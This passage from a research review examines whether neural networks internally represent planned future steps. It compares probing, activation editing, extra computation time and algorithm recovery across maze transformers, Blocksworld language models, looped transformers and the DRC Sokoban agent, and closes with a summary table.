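In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found internal maps in transformers that receive mazes as tokens. They could add connections to a map by activating features from a sparse autoencoder, but removing connections was harder. If plans behave similarly, an experiment that only suppresses a planned step could miss its effect. The models could also handle mazes with more connections than those in training when the researchers activated the features directly. They failed when the same mazes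 were given as tokens, so the difficulty seems to lie in reading the maze rather than in reasoning about it.

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, looked for representations of future actions in two language models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. In the task, Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of coloured blocks one block at a time. In one problem, the white block is on the grey block, and the grey block has to end up on the black one. The model must put the white block on the table before moving the grey one. A model that looks ahead might already represent "grey" when it is about to write "white".

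The researchers first trained both models on optimal plans, but the models still completed only 61% and 63% of the hardest problems, which take six steps. For 400 problems solved correctly, the researchers used probes to predict the block or place named at each later step. The probes could predict a few steps ahead, with lower accuracy for more distant steps.

These steps depend closely on one another, unlike the words of a couplet, but the start and goal states in the prompt already determine the answer. A probe might therefore detect that grey is out of place without the model having planned to move it. Men and colleagues' causal experiment blocked information from earlier steps, so it can't show whether the models use what they represent about later ones. The test set also had only about 80 problems.

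Testing language models on Sokoban in text would allow the most direct comparison with the DRC. The corridor tests by Monti and colleagues, described in the previous section, measured only the moves that the models wrote, so they provide no evidence about internal plans.

### Recurrence without a board

*Looped transformers* run the same few layers several times before producing an output, so they have recurrence but no board. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, analysed two small designs with three layers each. In their main task, the network receives a starting entity and a list of relations to apply in order. For example, it might follow relation A from entity 4, then relation B from the entity it reaches. The researchers trained the networks only on final answers, with up to 11 relations.

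The two designs solved the task differently. One, MR-Loop, keeps the current entity at a fixed position at the end of the input and updates it on every loop. Using the logit lens, the researchers could read the correct entity there after each loop, even on chains longer than those in training. The other, DR-Loop, stores each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that led to it, so the computation moves along the input.

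An experiment on 64 chains of 14 relations tested whether DR-Loop uses these entities. In each chain, the activations at the fifth relation were replaced with those from a run that started with a different entity. In 73.4% of cases, the final answer changed to the one that followed from that different entity.

The timing of such an edit also matters. A few loops after DR-Loop had computed an entity, the logit lens could still identify it 96.9% of the time, but the network could hardly use it any more. Inserting this older version at a later position gave a score of 0.038 for the correct next entity, compared with 0.650 for a fresh version. Adding a single direction to the old activations raised the score to 0.698. The activations therefore carry a kind of status as well as content, and an edit with the right content but the wrong status will fail.

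Both designs break down on much longer chains. In MR-Loop, the stored entity deteriorates. On 30-token inputs, the network got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When the researchers replaced the stored state with the one from a 20-token version of the same problem, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. The DRC's plans similarly fade on long routes.

A looped network can also give the right answer without representing every step. In another task, it repeatedly multiplies a number by a given factor, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the factor is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the network can compute later values without representing which one it had. Liang and colleagues found that earlier values were often hard to decode in tasks that allow such shortcuts. A probe may therefore fail because the network skipped a step rather than because it stored the step in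 a different form.

The logit lens is less reliable on larger recurrent models. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied it to Huginn, a language model that repeats a block of layers, as it answered 100 arithmetic questions. At one layer of the block, the logit lens mostly gave digits, but a second method, which passes the same activations through the model's final layers, gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". What the researchers could read also changed abruptly from one layer to the next. In the DRC, Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each layer.

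*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), an earlier paper by Liang and Pan, uses the logit lens to find when the correct intermediate values appear in a model that reasons in continuous vectors. If the values appear one after another, the model is probably calculating step by step, whereas an unusually early answer suggests a shortcut.

None of these tasks tests planning, because the input already specifies which operations to apply and in what order. The closest result to planning in such a network is still the unwritten backtracking mentioned in the previous section.

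### Where each method first fails

| Method | Board and recurrence | Board only | Recurrence only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding later steps | Works in Sokoban, less well in Mini PacMan | Works | Works for intermediate results; not tested on plans | Works on trees; a few steps in Blocksworld |
| Editing what the probe or lens decodes | Works | Works | Works for intermediate results | Works on a chess model's board; patching works on trees |
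| Giving more time | Works in Sokoban, within limits | Not possible | Works on somewhat longer chains, then fails | Only through extra tokens |
| Working out the algorithm | Main steps found | Parts found in Leela | Main steps found in small networks | Main steps found on trees |

Giving a network extra time is the only method that clearly depends on recurrence. It fails in networks without recurrence, whether or not they have a board.

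The small probe shared by all squares is the first tool to fail without a board. But the parts of a problem can have known positions even without one. Each edge in the tree network has its own token, as does each relation in DR-Loop, so the researchers knew which positions to examine before the network had written anything. In a couplet, they have to guess which positions to examine, which may be a greater obstacle than the lack of a board.

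The choice of test cases depends on the task rather than the network, since all four groups include problems with known solutions. Reading a model's reasoning only works if the model writes it out, so this method can't be compared across the table.

Decoding and editing have worked on at least one network in every group, and researchers have identified much of the algorithm in networks with neither a board nor recurrence. Lacking a board and recurrence therefore can't fully explain the weaker results on language models. Network size and breadth of training probably matter too, because almost all the successes without a board come from small networks trained on a single task. The two Blocksworld models are much larger, but Men and colleagues had trained them specifically on Blocksworld, and the results were modest.

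The table can't separate the effect of the board from that of training. The Sokoban agents learned from rewards and Leela from tree searches, while the tree network learned from correct paths and the chess models from human games. To isolate the board, researchers could train a recurrent agent on Sokoban with the same rewards but give it each level as a list of coordinates. To isolate recurrence, they could train a looped transformer on the tree task and see whether extra loops let it get more than five edges up from the goal. None of the studies above includes either experiment.
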